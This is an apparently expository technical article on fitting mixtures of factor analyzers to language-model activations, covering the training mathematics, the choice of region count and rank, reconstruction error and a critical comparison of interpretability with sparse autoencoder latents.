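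Shafran and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret the local subspace that the loadings span, not any single loading. The data also determine WWᵀ, and therefore how far activations spread in each direction of that subspace. A researcher who needs definite axes can take the principal directions of WWᵀ, which are unique up to sign if their variances differ. Without this step, a region's third loading depends on the random starting values, so comparing it with the third loading from another run is meaningless.

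### Why low rank makes the model affordable

Fitting a Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix to each region is impractical at this size. In 4,096 dimensions, each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, so 1,000 regions would need 8.4 billion, about as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B itself. With ten loading vectors per region and shared noise, the covariances of all 1,000 regions need only 41 million parameters.

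Fewer parameters alone would not make the model fast. The density requires the inverse and the determinant of C, which is still a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A standard inversion takes on the order of d³ operations, or 69 billion for each region, and it would be necessary again after every update of the parameters. Two identities replace C with the much smaller R × R matrix

L = I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W

The Woodbury identity gives the inverse:

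C⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹W L⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹

To check it, multiply the right-hand side by C = Ψ + WWᵀ. The result is

I + WWᵀΨ⁻¹ − W(I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)L⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹

The bracket is L, so it cancels L⁻¹. The last two terms then cancel each other, leaving I. The determinant follows from the rule that det(I + AB) equals det(I + BA), even if A and B are not square:

det C = det Ψ · det(I + Ψ⁻¹WWᵀ) = det Ψ · det L

Inverting Ψ is trivial because it is diagonal. Building L takes about dR² multiplications, or 410,000 with ten loadings, and inverting it takes about another thousand. The scaled distance is cheap as well. With b = WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ), it becomes

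(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ) − bᵀL⁻¹b

This takes roughly dR multiplications, or 41,000, instead of the 17 million a full inverse would need. The vector L⁻¹b is also the latent coordinate vector ẑ, so ẑ needs no separate calculation. In the worked example, L for region 1 is 37 and b is 48. The formulas give a determinant of 0.25 × 0.25 × 37 = 2.3125 and a scaled squared distance of 64 − 48²/37 = 1.73, as in the table.

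Ghahramani and Hinton used the identity for the inverse, and Gepperth (2023) writes out both identities in *Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*. The remaining computation grows with the number of regions, because each activation needs a density from every region. The largest MFAs by Shafran and colleagues have 32,000 regions and need about 1.3 billion multiplications per activation, compared with the roughly 8 billion that Llama-3.1-8B needs to process a token.

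### Expectation-maximization and gradient descent

There is no formula for the best parameters, because nobody knows which region and which latent coordinates lie behind each activation. Expectation-maximization (EM), the method of Ghahramani and Hinton, alternates between estimating these unknowns and updating the parameters:

1. In the E-step, compute the responsibilities for every activation, along with the mean and spread of the latent coordinates in each region.
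2. In the M-step, refit each region's centroid and loadings by a linear regression of the activations on their latent coordinates, in which each activation counts in proportion to its responsibility. Set each weight πₖ to the region's average responsibility, and set Ψ to the variance that remains in each coordinate.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and there is no step size to choose. The earlier algorithm by Hinton, Dayan and Revow needed an inner loop of gradient descent in each round to fit the individual factor analyzers, while the exact version solves a set of linear equations instead.

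Each round of EM goes through the whole data set before updating the model, which is difficult when the data set is large. Shafran and colleagues trained each of their main MFAs on 100 million activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 820 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Some versions of EM use small batches instead, but Gepperth considers their extra settings hard to tune.

Shafran and colleagues use gradient descent instead. They take a batch of B activations, compute the average negative log-likelihood

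ℒ = −(1/B) Σᵢ ln Σₖ πₖ N(xᵢ; μₖ, Cₖ)

and move all parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. This loss has no sparsity term. In an SAE, the penalty λ limits how many latents are active, whereas in an MFA the small number of regions per activation follows from the model itself. The two methods also measure errors differently, since an SAE counts an error of a given size equally in every coordinate and an MFA counts it less where the noise variance is high.

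Responsibilities also appear in gradient descent. For a single activation, the gradient of ln p(x) with respect to a centroid is

rₖ(x) Cₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

Each activation pulls on a region's centroid in proportion to that region's responsibility for the activation. If a region has almost no responsibility for any activation in the batch, its centroid hardly moves.

Xu and Jordan (1994) showed that EM and gradient descent are closely related for ordinary Gaussian mixtures, where an EM step is the gradient multiplied by a particular matrix. For example, EM moves the centroid μₖ to the responsibility-weighted mean of the data. This step is the sum of the gradients above multiplied by Cₖ/Σᵢ rₖ(xᵢ), so EM takes longer steps in directions where the region is wide. Gradient descent lacks this automatic scaling, but each update needs only one batch.

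Both the loss and the optimizer had been used before. *Automatic Differentiation in Mixture Models* (2018) proposed fitting MFAs by gradient methods, using software to compute the derivatives. Richardson and Weiss did so on GPUs the same year, and *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reused their code to fit mixtures to images of handwritten digits.

Gradient descent has numerical problems that EM avoids. For example, a step can make a noise variance negative. Gepperth prevents this by learning the square root of the inverse variance. He also warns that inverting matrices can be unstable while the parameters are far from a good solution. His version learns the inverse covariance directly, as a diagonal matrix minus a low-rank one, so a trained model needs no inversions. The subtraction can produce an invalid covariance matrix, so the program must check after every step and shrink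 any loading that has grown too long.

### Training on activations

The procedure that Shafran and colleagues used for their main MFAs has four steps:

1. Run the language model on text from The Pile and store the residual stream at one layer. They chose layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, about one third and two thirds of the way through each model.
2. Run K-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and use its cluster centres as the first centroids. Set every weight to 1/K and the noise matrix to the identity, and draw the entries of all loadings from a standard normal distribution.
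3. Minimize the negative log-likelihood on 100 million activations. This changes the centroids, loadings, weights and noise together.
4. Compute the responsibilities for new activations and assign each to its most likely region, or keep the responsibilities as weights.

Each layer needs its own MFA. For tests on a single task, the researchers fitted much smaller MFAs with at most 250 regions. They trained these for 400 passes over the data, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001. Appapogu and colleagues later repeated the large-scale procedure on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. They trained MFAs from scratch with 9,000 regions and kept the original settings, apart from the number of loadings.

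The likelihood has many local optima, so the result depends on the starting point. Shafran and colleagues compared K-means with two simpler ways to place the initial centroids: picking activations at random and drawing vectors from a spherical normal distribution. Training stopped when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.001 between steps.

| First centroids | Steps to convergence | Distance between final centroids (mean ± standard deviation) | Quality of the optimum |
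|---|---|---|---|
| Random activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 | Worse than K-means |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 | Best |
| Random vectors | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 | Often poor |

Initializing the centroids with random vectors worked worst. Training took 39% more steps than with K-means and often ended in a poor solution. Many centroids may have started so far from the data that they had almost no responsibility for any activation, and therefore received almost no gradient. The small standard deviation of the distances between the final centroids suggests this, because independent draws from a round normal distribution in thousands of dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart.

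The choice between the other two is closer. Starting from random activations took 7% fewer steps, but this difference means little because there is only one figure per method. It also avoids the computation K-means needs, which the step counts don't include, and scales more easily to very large data sets. But it reached a lower likelihood, and its centroids were less evenly spread. A random sample contains many activations from crowded areas and a few isolated ones, so some regions start very close together while others start far from the rest. Shafran and colleagues suggest redrawing centroids that start too close together, but leave this to future work.

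Gepperth had better results with random starts, though on a much easier problem. He fitted 25 regions with four loadings each to 784-pixel images of digits and clothing, and all ten repetitions converged. He considers it essential that the centroids settle first, so he trained only the centroids for the first 15 passes over the data and all parameters for the next 50. The same schedule might help with activations, but a region that no activation influences would stay where it is under any schedule.

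K-means uses Euclidean distance, so the massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe could take up some of the first centroids or, if their values vary enough, determine most of the clusters. Training can later redraw the boundaries, as in the worked example, where the likelihood favors a component other than the one with the nearest centroid. But gradient descent only improves on the solution near its starting point, so checking for such outliers before running K-means is safer than relying on training to correct for them.

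## Choosing the number and size of regions

Before fitting an MFA, one must choose the number of regions, K, and the number of loadings in each region, R. Increasing K makes each region narrower, so its loadings have less variation to describe, but it also adds parameters and leaves fewer activations from which to learn each region. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from one set of runs.

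### The largest runs

Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 large MFAs, one for each combination of two models, two layers and three values of K (1,000, 8,000 and 32,000). They gave each MFA 10 loadings per region and used the training procedure described earlier. Only K varies within a layer, so its effects are easy to isolate, but a larger K also leaves less data for each region. The 100 million training activations average 100,000 per region at K = 1,000 but only 3,125 at K = 32,000. At K = 32,000, the K-means sample of 4 million activations averages only 125 per cluster.

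An MFA has K centroids and KR loading vectors, each with d coordinates, so it has about K(1 + R)d parameters. The weights and the noise matrix add very little. An SAE with N latents has about 2Nd parameters, because each latent has one vector in the encoder and one in the decoder. The activation dimension d is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline SAEs have about 65,000 latents for Gemma and 131,000 for Llama.

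| Featurizer for one layer | Dictionary vectors | Parameters, Gemma-2-2B | Parameters, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, K = 1,000 | 11,000 | 25 million | 45 million |
| MFA, K = 8,000 | 88,000 | 203 million | 360 million |
| MFA, K = 32,000 | 352,000 | 811 million | 1,442 million |
| Baseline SAE | 65,536 (Gemma), 131,072 (Llama) | 302 million | 1,074 million |

The comparison therefore did not match the MFAs and SAEs in size. The middle MFA is smaller than the SAE in both models, while the largest has 2.7 times as many parameters as the SAE in Gemma and 1.3 times as many in Llama. Gemma Scope's SAEs were also trained on at least 40 times as many tokens as the MFAs. Any of these mismatches could cause a small difference in score between the two methods, so such a difference is weak evidence of which assumption about geometry is better.

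The largest MFAs are also big relative to the language models. Using one for each of Llama's 32 layers would take 46 billion parameters in total, almost six times as many as Llama has.

No published MFA of language model activations appears to have more than 32,000 regions. Appapogu and colleagues later used only 9,000, even for Gemma-3-27B. With 16 loadings, the most they used, the Gemma-3-27B MFA has about 0.8 billion parameters, roughly as many as the largest MFA for Gemma-2-2B.

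Public SAEs now exist for more models, though not necessarily with larger dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Those for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, have 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The widest SAEs in the original Gemma Scope already had about a million, 16 times as many as the Gemma baseline for MFA.

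### What more regions change

Shafran and colleagues labelled a sample of regions as broad (covering a theme, such as films) or narrow (covering a specific pattern, such as the word "in"). The share of narrow regions grew with K in both models, but much more in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, most regions were still broad at K = 32,000. They conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's mainly by meaning. They suggest that differences in normalization and attention may be partly responsible, but they did not test this.

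The researchers labelled each loading as semantic if it separated contexts by meaning, or syntactic if it separated them by form, such as capital letters or punctuation. Semantic loadings became more common as K increased, even though a larger K produces more narrow regions, and narrow regions had more syntactic variation than broad ones at every size. The variation within regions must therefore have become more dependent on context. A plausible reason is that when regions are scarce, a region for "in" also has to cover "In", and the difference in capitalization takes up part of its local subspace. Once "In" has its own region, those loadings can describe differences between contexts.

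Larger MFAs did not consistently steer the models better. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the additional regions mainly split broad concepts into more specific ones, each of which still matches its description well. In that case, K determines how specific the concepts are but has little effect on how well each region works. Someone who only wants to steer towards broad themes could start with 1,000 regions and 1/32 of the parameters.

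They also tried the opposite extreme, a single factor analyzer, in tests that swap the part of an activation carrying a particular variable. It did as well as a mixture for the continent, country and language of a place. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 35.0% in Gemma and from 70.5% to 34.8% in Llama. They attribute this drop to the loss of locality. However, the single analyzer had only as many loadings as one region of the mixture, which had up to 250 regions, so it also lost most of the mixture's capacity. A fairer test would give it more loadings.

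Larger dictionaries are not always better for SAEs either. When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of Qwen3-1.7B's attention layers with SAE reconstructions, the 65,000-latent dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-latent ones with the same number of active latents. They suspect the cause is feature splitting, in which stable features break up into finer but less consistent ones.

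### Reconstruction error

Shafran and colleagues measured how much of an activation the decomposition preserves by reconstructing 10 million activations on Wikipedia text and reporting the mean squared error per coordinate. The K-means baseline replaces each activation with the nearest cluster centre. Errors are comparable only within a row, because activations differ in scale between layers and models.

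| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | K-means, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | K-means, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.896 | 1.265 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.678 | 6.622 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

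The SAE has a lower error than the MFA in eight of the twelve comparisons, not in all settings as Shafran and colleagues write. All three MFAs have a much lower error at layer 8 of Llama, and the largest MFA's error is lower by 2.6% at layer 18 of Gemma. The paper's explanation is reasonable for the cases where the SAE does better. An SAE can use a different combination of directions for every activation, whereas an MFA is mostly limited to ten loadings around one centroid. The measure also favours SAEs, since they train directly on squared error and MFAs do not.

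At layer 8 of Llama, even K-means with 1,000 centres beats the SAE. This is odd, because one of 1,000 fixed points seems unlikely to describe an activation better than a sum of directions from a large dictionary. A few badly reconstructed outliers would be enough to cause this result. If one token in a thousand had an error of 280 in a single coordinate, that would add 0.019 to the mean, which is the whole gap between the SAE and the larger MFAs. It is unknown whether Llama's massive activations explain the result, but repeating the measurement without the first token of each text would be a simple check.

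Shafran and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond 8,000 regions, but the slowdown is mild in two of the three rows with enough digits to compare. In those three rows, the error falls by 14–20% from 1,000 to 8,000 regions and by another 4–12% from 8,000 to 32,000. The first step multiplies the number of regions by eight and the second only by four. Per doubling, the reduction slows from 6.6% to 5.5% at layer 6 of Gemma and from 7.3% to 6.1% at layer 22 of Llama. At layer 18 of Gemma, it drops by more than half, from 4.8% to 2.2%. Some of the slowdown may come from having a quarter as much data per region at 32,000 regions as at 8,000.

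The loadings reduce error more than the extra regions do. At three of the four layers, an MFA with 1,000 regions has a slightly lower error than K-means with 32,000 centres, and at layer 8 of Llama the two errors are equal after rounding. The MFA uses about a third as many vectors.

### How many loadings per region

Shafran and colleagues chose ten loadings for every region as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and limiting the compute needed for training. If the local dimension varies, ten is too many for some regions and too few for others. Extra loadings fit noise, and variation that the loadings don't capture goes into the noise matrix Ψ. Because all regions share Ψ, uncaptured variation in one region raises the assumed noise for all of them, which makes every region less sensitive to displacements in the affected coordinates.

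The reconstruction errors show roughly how much of the local variance ten loadings capture. The K-means error is the variance around the cluster centres, and the MFA error is 25–32% lower, excluding layer 8 of Llama, so about 70% of the local variance remains unexplained. This can be consistent with the intrinsic dimensions of about ten that Lee and colleagues measured, because the unexplained variance may be faint noise spread over many directions. In the earlier example of ten real directions with faint noise in all 4,096, ten perfect loadings would explain only 20% of the variance. The remaining 70% could also be structure that needs more loadings. Fitting MFAs with increasing R would help to distinguish the two cases, because once only even noise is left, each extra loading should reduce the error by the same tiny amount.

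Appapogu and colleagues varied R, training separate MFAs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 loadings. They compared the MFAs on how well each steered towards a concept, and they report the score of the best R for each concept, so the results don't give a single recommended value. For methods that fit a single subspace to labelled examples of a concept, they found that scores were generally stable across this range, though more dimensions helped slightly for some concepts.

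Another approach is to give each part more dimensions than it needs and see how many it uses. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, did this for the vision model DINOv3. Their featurizers describe activations as sums of blocks, small groups of directions that switch on or off together. For each block, they computed the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the variance is spread. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the variance along the principal directions, then

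effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9, even if the block has ten directions available. In two of the three designs, 16-dimensional blocks had an effective rank of roughly 10, and in the third it was below 3. A stricter measure, which gives more weight to the direction with the largest share, averaged between two and four in all three designs.

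The same calculation works for an MFA region, using the principal variances of WWᵀ, but the values from DINOv3 do not apply. Regions should need more dimensions than blocks, because a region's offset has to represent everything that distinguishes an activation from the region's centroid, while a block has to represent only one feature among several.

### Weighing size against error

Because reconstruction error tends to fall as a featurizer grows, it cannot settle the choice of size by itself. Fel and colleagues instead use the description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a chosen accuracy. It adds up four costs:

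1. naming the active blocks
2. recording the coordinates within them, at about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits for a direction with variance σ², where δ is the accepted squared error
3. recording what the reconstruction misses, by the same formula
4. storing the dictionary, at ½ log₂ N bits per parameter, divided among the N activations that share it

On DINOv3, the total was lowest at a block size of about three for one design and between one and three for another. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues are more confident that small blocks are generally better than they are about any exact size.

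This method also gives a rough test for K. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 regions adds two bits for naming the region, because there are four times as many. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also adds 1.08 billion parameters. Spread over 100 million activations, these parameters add another 144 bits per activation. The total increase is about 0.036 bits for each of the 4,096 coordinates. If the accepted error is small and the residual shrinks evenly in all directions, a 5% fall in squared error saves the same number of bits. The threshold is practically the same for Gemma, since the added parameter bits and the savings both scale with the number of coordinates.

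The measured reductions were 11% at layer 6 of Gemma, 12% at layer 22 of Llama and 4% at layer 18 of Gemma. The largest MFA would therefore be worthwhile at the first two of these layers but not at the third. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 regions needs a reduction of only about 1.5% to be worthwhile, and the reduction is well above that at all three layers. These are estimates from rounded errors, and the large MFAs would be less attractive if a coarser error were acceptable.

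### Activations outside the training data

An MFA places regions only where the training text produced activations. An activation far from every region still receives an assignment, but the MFA reconstructs it badly.

The two-region example from the previous section shows that a region can have a responsibility near 1 and still reconstruct an activation poorly. If the activation moves from (4, 0) to (4, 10), region 2, centred at (4, 2), becomes more than 10³⁰ times as likely as region 1, so its responsibility is almost exactly 1. But its only loading is horizontal, so the reconstruction stays at the centroid. The error is 8, or 16 standard deviations of the noise.

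SAEs also depend on their training text, but they should work better on unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, because they can add directions that never occurred together in training. The Wikipedia test does not measure this weakness, since The Pile includes Wikipedia. Appapogu and colleagues provide a more demanding case. They fitted MFAs on The Pile, which dates from 2020, and then steered instruction-tuned models while the models answered user requests. Activations from such exchanges may lie outside the MFAs' regions.

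A simple safeguard is to compute the density p(x) for held-out training text and find the value that only 1% of activations fall below. If far more than 1% of activations in a new application fall below that value, the regions and their descriptions are unreliable for that application.

### Combinations that remain untested

Nobody appears to have fitted an MFA to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Other featurizers have reached that size. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the developers of ITDA applied it to Llama-3.1 405B on a single consumer GPU. ITDA builds a dictionary from actual activations, repeatedly adding those that the existing dictionary approximates worst. It needs about 1% of the training time and data of an SAE, but it usually performs worse. At Llama-3.1 405B's width of 16,384, an MFA with 32,000 regions and ten loadings each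 would have 5.8 billion parameters, and 100 million activations would take up 3.3 terabytes. Both are large but manageable, so the lack of results does not show that MFAs fail at this scale.

How K, R and the amount of data interact is also unknown. Shafran and colleagues varied K in their large runs while holding R and the data fixed, and Appapogu and colleagues varied R with K fixed. A budget of 88,000 vectors allows 8,000 regions with ten loadings each, about 5,200 with 16, or about 29,300 with two. No published comparison shows which of these is best, or whether the best choice changes with a billion activations instead of 100 million.

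### Signs of too few or too many regions

There is no established rule for choosing K and R on activations, but some measurements of a fitted MFA can help guide the choice. The most direct is the log-likelihood of held-out text. If it still rises clearly with each doubling of K, there are too few regions. If it levels off or falls while the training likelihood keeps rising, there are too many for the amount of data.

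Individual regions can also show that K is too small. Latent coordinates should be normally distributed within a region, so two separate peaks along a principal direction suggest that the region combines two groups. Typical contexts that have nothing in common also suggest this. If a region looks coherent but its effective rank is close to R, and its reconstruction errors still have a few strong directions, it probably needs more loadings rather than a larger K.

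With too many regions, some will have almost no weight, and their loadings will change completely when training starts from another random seed. Pairs of regions may also have nearly the same centroid and subspace and split the same activations almost arbitrarily. Several regions often cover one broad concept, so neighbouring regions with similar themes are redundant only if their typical contexts do not differ in any way that matters for the task.

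## Reading regions and comparing them with sparse autoencoder latents

A fitted MFA contains centroids, loadings and weights, but no names for its regions. Researchers have to read texts whose activations fall inside a region to find out what it represents. SAE latents also come without names, so the two methods can be compared on how well people understand the regions and the latents. Shafran and colleagues report a large advantage for MFA in this comparison, but they tested the two methods differently.

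### From a region to a description

The reading procedure has three steps:

1. Collect contexts whose activations have a high likelihood p(x | k) under the region, highlight the token in each one, and summarize what they have in common. Shafran and colleagues used 25 contexts per region.
2. Compute the latent coordinates of the region's activations. For each coordinate, read the 12 contexts with the highest values and the 12 with the lowest. Describe the two ends separately, because the sign of a loading is arbitrary and both ends can have a meaning.
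3. Move an activation towards the centroid, or add a loading to it, and list the tokens that the model now promotes most strongly as its next word.

Likelihood is a better criterion than responsibility for choosing the contexts, because an activation can have a responsibility near 1 in a region that fits it badly. However, likelihood is highest near the centroid, so a description based on these contexts may not fit activations at the edge of the region.

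Two regions from Llama-3.1-8B show what the third step produces:

| Intervention | Film and fiction genres | The token "National" |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | thriller, horror, sitcom, romance, fantasy | Association, Institute, Museum, Infantry, Championship |
| Loading 1 | fantasy, tale, RPG, realms | Register, Historic |
| Loading 2 | sitcom, television, series | League, Football, Hockey |
| Loading 3 | detective, espionage, spy | Commission, Committee, Congress |

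The genre region covers many words on one theme, and its loadings separate fantasy, television and spy fiction. The other region covers the single token "National". Its centroid promotes "Museum" and "Association" rather than "National" because the model uses the activation at that token to predict the next word. Its loadings separate historic registers, sports leagues and political bodies. Gemma-2-2B has some similar regions. In a region for "developing", the loadings separate developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. In one for "secure", they separate email, cryptography and fastening objects together.

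Shafran and colleagues present these lists only as qualitative evidence because the choice of axes is arbitrary. Another training run could produce the same subspace for "National" but with an axis that mixes sports leagues and political bodies.

### How reliable the labels are

Shafran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions as broad or narrow, and their loadings as semantic or syntactic. A region counted as narrow if its contexts shared one token or a fixed phrase or structure. An end of a loading counted as semantic if its pattern would remain after paraphrasing. Both tasks also allowed the label "no pattern", but people and the model rarely chose it, and the results exclude it. The sample size is unclear because the paper reports both 250 regions from each MFA and 600 in total, but 250 from each of 12 MFAs would be 3,000.

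Three non-expert annotators checked the labels for 29 regions and agreed with one another and with GPT-5-mini on all of them. The task was almost mechanical, since the instructions told them to choose "narrow" whenever the token was the same. With only 29 regions, the check could also have missed a true disagreement rate of up to about 10%.

The loadings were much harder to label. Graduate and doctoral students in natural language processing labelled 58 of them, and Shafran and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

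κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The mean kappa between the students was 0.29. If both labels are equally common, two students agreed on about 65% of the loadings, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between GPT-5-mini and the students was higher, with a mean kappa of 0.44. GPT-5-mini also passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. That test compares the model's agreement with the other annotators to each person's agreement with them, so it is easier to pass when people agree less with one another.

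The model's labels may still be good despite these numbers. If errors are independent and both labels are equally common, these numbers are consistent with students who are right 77% of the time and a model that is right 91% of the time. But this calculation assumes that each loading has a correct label, which is doubtful because loadings can rotate. An axis halfway between a difference in topic and a difference in capitalization is neither semantic nor syntactic, and such axes may cause some of the disagreement.

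People can agree much better on SAE latents, at least with help. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted latents into categories with a kappa of 0.79, but both had access to the same suggestions from GPT-4o, which probably increased their agreement.

The claims about broad and narrow regions are therefore more reliable than those about loadings. Semantic loadings may still become more common as K grows, because the same model labelled MFAs of every size, but the exact shares are not very reliable.

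### Themes that span several regions

A single region often covers only part of a theme. To find the rest, Shafran and colleagues linked each centroid to its nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance and explored outwards from selected regions. One neighbourhood they found covers emotions, with separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings.

GPT-5-mini checked how often neighbouring regions share a theme, using 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions. For each one, it compared typical contexts from the region and its three nearest neighbours and counted the neighbours with the same theme. It found at least one for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. On average, 39% of the neighbours (1.17 of three) shared the region's theme.

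The study has no baseline for the 39% figure. The prompt told GPT-5-mini to count a neighbour if its theme was clearly related, "even if a bit different", so some unrelated regions may have been counted. Repeating the test with three random regions instead of the neighbours would show how often this happens. The rate for random regions is probably far below 39%, since the 8,000 regions cover many subjects. The distance measure may also miss some related regions because it ignores the loadings. Two elongated regions can touch even when their centroids are far apart.

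39% of the regions had no related neighbour among the nearest three, so closeness alone is not enough to group regions into a concept. Shafran and colleagues criticize SAEs because they spread a concept with several dimensions over many latents that the dictionary doesn't connect, so researchers have to group them afterwards. MFA reduces this problem, because one region can contain several dimensions of variation and nearby centroids are often related, but someone still has to decide which regions make up "emotions".

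### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues compared the MFAs with 8,000 regions to the public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For activations from Wikipedia text, they first added up the parts of each decomposition in order of size and plotted the partial sums in three dimensions. In the two examples they show, the SAE's path to the activation has many small steps, while the MFA's has two, one to the centroid and one for the offset. This difference follows from the design of MFA, since one region usually has almost all the responsibility.

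They then measured how much of each decomposition people can understand. Both methods write the reconstruction as a sum of parts, x̂ = v₁ + v₂ + …. For an MFA, the parts are the centroid μₖ and the offset Wₖẑₖ. For an SAE, each active latent contributes one part, its direction multiplied by its strength. The interpretability fraction is the share of the parts' total length that belongs to interpretable parts:

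IF(x) = Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over interpretable parts / Σ ‖vᵢ‖ over all parts

For example, suppose an MFA splits an activation into a centroid of length 9 and an offset of length 3. If both are interpretable, the fraction is 1. If only the centroid is, the fraction is 9/12 = 0.75. An SAE might split the same activation into ten latents, four with lengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and six with length 0.5 each. If only the longest is interpretable, the fraction is 4/13 = 0.31.

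Shafran and colleagues scored 50 activations for each method and found an average of 0.96 ± 0.2 for MFA and 0.29 ± 0.2 for SAEs. Weighting by length seems to matter little for the SAEs, because only about 25% of the active latents were interpretable by a simple count as well. If ±0.2 is a standard deviation, almost all the MFA scores were 0 or 1, because scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.96 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.196. Forty-eight scores of 1 and two of 0 would give exactly that maximum.

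The gap is too large to be chance, but the fraction favours MFA in several ways. Fewer parts usually have broader descriptions, which are easier to match to a context. This raises the expected fraction, which would not depend on the number of parts if each part were equally likely to be interpretable. The fraction also does not reward a description for being specific. In the extreme case, a model with one region and no loadings would reconstruct every activation as the average activation. "Text" would accurately describe that single part, so the fraction would always be 1.

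The fraction also ignores whatever a decomposition leaves out, because its denominator contains only the parts in the reconstruction. Ten loadings leave roughly 70% of the variance around the centroids unexplained, and this does not count against the MFA.

A third problem is that the fraction treats the average of all activations differently for centroids and SAEs. Every centroid is an absolute position, so it includes this average, and if the centroid is interpretable, the average's full length counts as interpretable too. An SAE can store the average in its constant vector d, which the fraction does not count. If the SAE in the example had a constant vector of length 8 and the fraction counted it as interpretable, the fraction would rise from 0.31 to 12/21 = 0.57, with no change to any latent. Subtracting the average from every centroid before measuring its length would remove the centroids'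 advantage.

### Different questions for each method

The parts of the two decompositions also had to meet different standards. For an MFA offset, students looked at the ten activations in the region with the most similar latent coordinates and the ten with the least similar. They accepted the offset if the activation and the similar ten shared a concept that was absent or much weaker in the other ten. Any concept they noticed in the examples could count, because they did not need a description written in advance.

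An SAE latent had to match an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE latents with automatically generated descriptions. A language model read the token, its context and the descriptions of the active latents, and judged whether each description was semantically relevant to the token. Its judgments agreed fairly well with 100 human annotations (κ = 0.61), so the judge is probably not the main problem. But this test is stricter than asking whether a latent is understandable, because a latent for a grammatical pattern or a word's position could be understandable without being semantically relevant to the token. Neuronpedia's descriptions are also based on the contexts that activate a latent most strongly, so they may fit worse when the latent is only weakly active.

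The test activations came from The Pile, the same dataset Shafran and colleagues used to train the MFAs. This may have helped the MFAs, since they reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly.

### The quality of automatic descriptions

A wrong description can make a coherent latent look uninterpretable. The most relevant evidence is in *SAEExplainer*, where He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Neuronpedia's descriptions of latents from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, although not from the dictionaries used as baselines for MFA. They had a language model write ten sentences from each description and counted how many activated the latent to at least half its recorded maximum. The table shows the percentage of sentences that did so for descriptions by three models, based on 300 latents per layer.

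| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini (default) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

In the two smaller models, better descriptions of the same latents raised the score by 60–90%. The gains in Gemma-2-27B were smaller, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than the default at one layer. In a separate test, three people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the latent. On average, they were right for 31 of 50 latents with the default descriptions and about 44 with descriptions from the study's own method. Guessing would give 25.

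This matters for the interpretability fraction because Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to describe the MFA's regions, whereas an older model described the SAE latents if they used Neuronpedia's default descriptions. An improvement of 60–90% would raise the SAEs' fraction from 0.29 to about 0.5. This estimate is rough because generating sentences that activate a latent is a different task from matching a description to a context.

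Some latents may have no good description at all. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 200 random latents from a 262,000-latent SAE for Gemma-3-27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the most strongly activating contexts had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so perfect descriptions would have increased the share of understandable latents from 11.5% to only 22.5%. This supports the view that many SAE latents are themselves hard to interpret, though these were random latents from a much larger dictionary, not the ones active on a particular token.

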